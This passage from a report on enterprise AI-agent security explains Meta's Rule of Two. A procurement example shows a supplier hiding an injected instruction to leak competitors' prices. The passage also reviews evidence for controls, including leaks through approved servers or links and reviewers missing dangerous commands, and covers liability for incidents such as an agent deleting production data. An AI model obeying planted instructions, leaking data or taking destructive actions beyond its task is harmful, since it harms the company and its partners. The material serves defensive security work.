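- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

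If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision of the agent, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers deletions, payments and other changes.

The limit applies to a whole session because the model continues to process text it has already read. Meta allows an agent that has read the web to open internal records if it first permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Starting a new session removes the untrusted text unless the agent carries it over in saved notes.

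Suppose a furniture maker has a procurement agent that can read supplier emails, see the prices in every supplier's contract and send messages. A timber supplier hides an instruction in a quotation, telling the agent to reply with competing suppliers' prices. The table compares the original agent with two designs that follow the rule.

| | Original agent | Drafting agent (A and B) | Replying agent (A and C) |
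|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier emails** | Reads all of them | Reads all of them | Reads one supplier's emails per session |
| **Contract prices** | Sees them | Sees them | Has no access |
| **Messages** | Sends them without approval | Writes drafts, which an employee checks and sends | Replies to that supplier without approval |
| **Result of the hidden instruction** | May send competitors' prices | May put the prices in a draft, which the employee can stop | Has no competitors' prices to send |
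| **Function given up** | None | Answering suppliers when no employee is available | Comparing quotations with existing contracts |

The drafting agent's software must show drafts without loading images or links. Otherwise the prices could leak through a web address, as customer data did in ForcedLeak, before the employee has read the draft. The employee also has to read the draft carefully. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail because someone confirms a warning without thinking.

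The replying agent reads only one supplier's emails per session because the mailbox is itself private data, and another supplier's quotation can be as confidential as a contract. Even with this limit, a hidden instruction could make the agent accept bad terms or promise an order, so the company should restrict it to routine messages, such as asking for a missing delivery date. The rule has a weakness here, since an agent with only A and C can still do harm if the company hasn't restricted what it can change.

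The furniture maker could use both designs for different jobs, but it would have to keep them separate. If the replying agent could request prices from the drafting agent, it would have all three properties again, as the cooperating agents did at ServiceNow.

Meta also says that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent apparently read no hostile text, so the rule would have let it work unsupervised with access to production data and the ability to delete that data.

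### What evidence supports each control

Neither the joint guidance nor Meta's article reports measurements of how well its recommendations work. Studies of particular tools provide evidence for some of the recommendations, and the others are based on established security practice or on reasoning about how attacks work.

| Control | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow access** | In tests of AgentBouncer, successful attacks fell from 99.41% to 10.59% | Measured in a prototype |
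| **Restricted outgoing connections** | ZTAC blocked many attacks, but two hid a secret in traffic to an approved server | Measured as part of a larger system, so the separate effect is unknown |
| **Human confirmation** | People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 59.6% of overreaching actions in Yan's | Measured, with results that depend heavily on what people see and how often |
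| **Separate identities** | They let a company distinguish agents and cut one off | Established practice |
| **Short-lived credentials** | An expired token fails whoever holds it | Established practice |
| **Controlled updates** | Checking a download against the reviewed version would have exposed the replacement in Plugin4Shell | Established practice, supported by disclosed flaws |
| **Protected logs** | They help people investigate, but often only after the harm | Established practice |
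| **Tested revocation** | A drill can reveal forgotten credentials | Established practice |
| **Rule of Two** | Removing one property breaks the sequence that a data leak needs | Reasoning, with no published test of the whole rule |

"Established practice" is good evidence for some of these controls. For example, a company doesn't need an experiment with agents to know that a service can refuse an expired token. It doesn't know how much useful work a control will prevent, or how often its own staff will find a way around it, but it can learn this from a trial with one team.

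Some of the agencies' other recommendations have much weaker support. They suggest giving agents trust scores and having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but the guidance cites no tests of either method. Agents that use the same model may share the same weakness, so one planted instruction could work on all of them. There is better evidence for using a separate model to review actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does, although that model also misses some dangerous commands.

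The guidance also says that agents should consider how much to trust each data source. This may help, but a company shouldn't rely on it, because models can mistake one source for another.

### Do strict limits drive staff to unapproved tools?

A procurement agent that has to wait for an employee before every reply may save little time. *Agents Rule of Two*, a guide from the software vendor Oso, warns that following the rule rigidly can make a product worse by restricting what the agent can do. ZTAC, for example, did not complete some of the longer workflows in its tests.

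Employees who find the approved agent too limited may use another one that the company does not control. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that many organisations already had agents their IT and security teams did not know about. A written ban is therefore not enough, although the finding does not prove that strict rules caused the problem, because some of those organisations may have had no approved agent.

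Technical controls may not find unapproved agents. A registry can block an agent that presents an unknown identity, but an agent on an employee's computer may use the employee's login and look like the employee. Giving staff an approved agent that does the job well is therefore also a security measure.

Some limits on an agent interfere with work much more than others. Frequent approval requests interrupt people, whereas a narrow credential goes unnoticed until a task needs more access. A sandbox can even reduce permission prompts, as Anthropic's did. A company can therefore keep most of the agent's benefit by restricting what it can reach and requiring approval only for a few serious actions. The company also needs a quick way for employees to request more access, because someone who has to wait two weeks for it will probably look for another tool.

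The company may not need an agent. The joint guidance suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. If the furniture maker only wants to acknowledge each quotation, an ordinary automatic reply does that without reading the email.

### Who is responsible: the model developer, the tool vendor or the customer?

The joint guidance tells organisations to "clearly assign responsibility" for errors and to define legal accountability in their policies. It doesn't specify how a model developer, a tool vendor and a customer should divide that responsibility. An organisation can use an internal policy to make a manager responsible for an agent, but that policy can't make a vendor pay for damage the agent causes.

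The guidance divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators, but these groups overlap. Its advice on training models is for those who develop and sell agents, although a vendor that buys its model from another company can do little about the model's training. It recommends that developers build strong identities into their agents. If they don't, the customer may have no good way to add them, even though its data is at risk.

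Singapore's approach is clearer about the company that buys an agent, which remains accountable even when a third party supplies it. The company therefore cannot tell an injured customer that the software was to blame. The approach does not settle how much the company can recover from the vendor, or what the vendor owes if the model it bought was faulty.

The model developer, the agent's maker, the hosting company and the customer could each have reduced the risk at PocketOS, but none of the guides explains how to divide such a loss among them.

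The October practices' definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody told the agent to take. It excludes actions caused by prompt injection because it counts them as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. The PocketOS deletion would probably meet the definition, while the leaks in SalesBleed would not, although they would still be ordinary cybersecurity incidents. A company often won't know in the first hours whether prompt injection was the cause, so its response plan should cover both kinds of incident.

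In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices neglect outsiders who suffer the damage. The criticism is somewhat harsh, since the practices include coordinating with affected parties and accepting reports from them. But Parnes, who co-founded a security company, also points out that the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps and the customer holds the logs from its own systems, so neither can easily reconstruct an incident alone.

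A customer can use its contract to require the vendor to keep session records for a fixed period and hand them over within a day of an incident. The contract can also specify who will suspend the agent and who will notify the people affected. Large companies may be able to negotiate such terms, but a company the size of PocketOS will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. It should therefore check before deployment whether it can export the agent's records itself.
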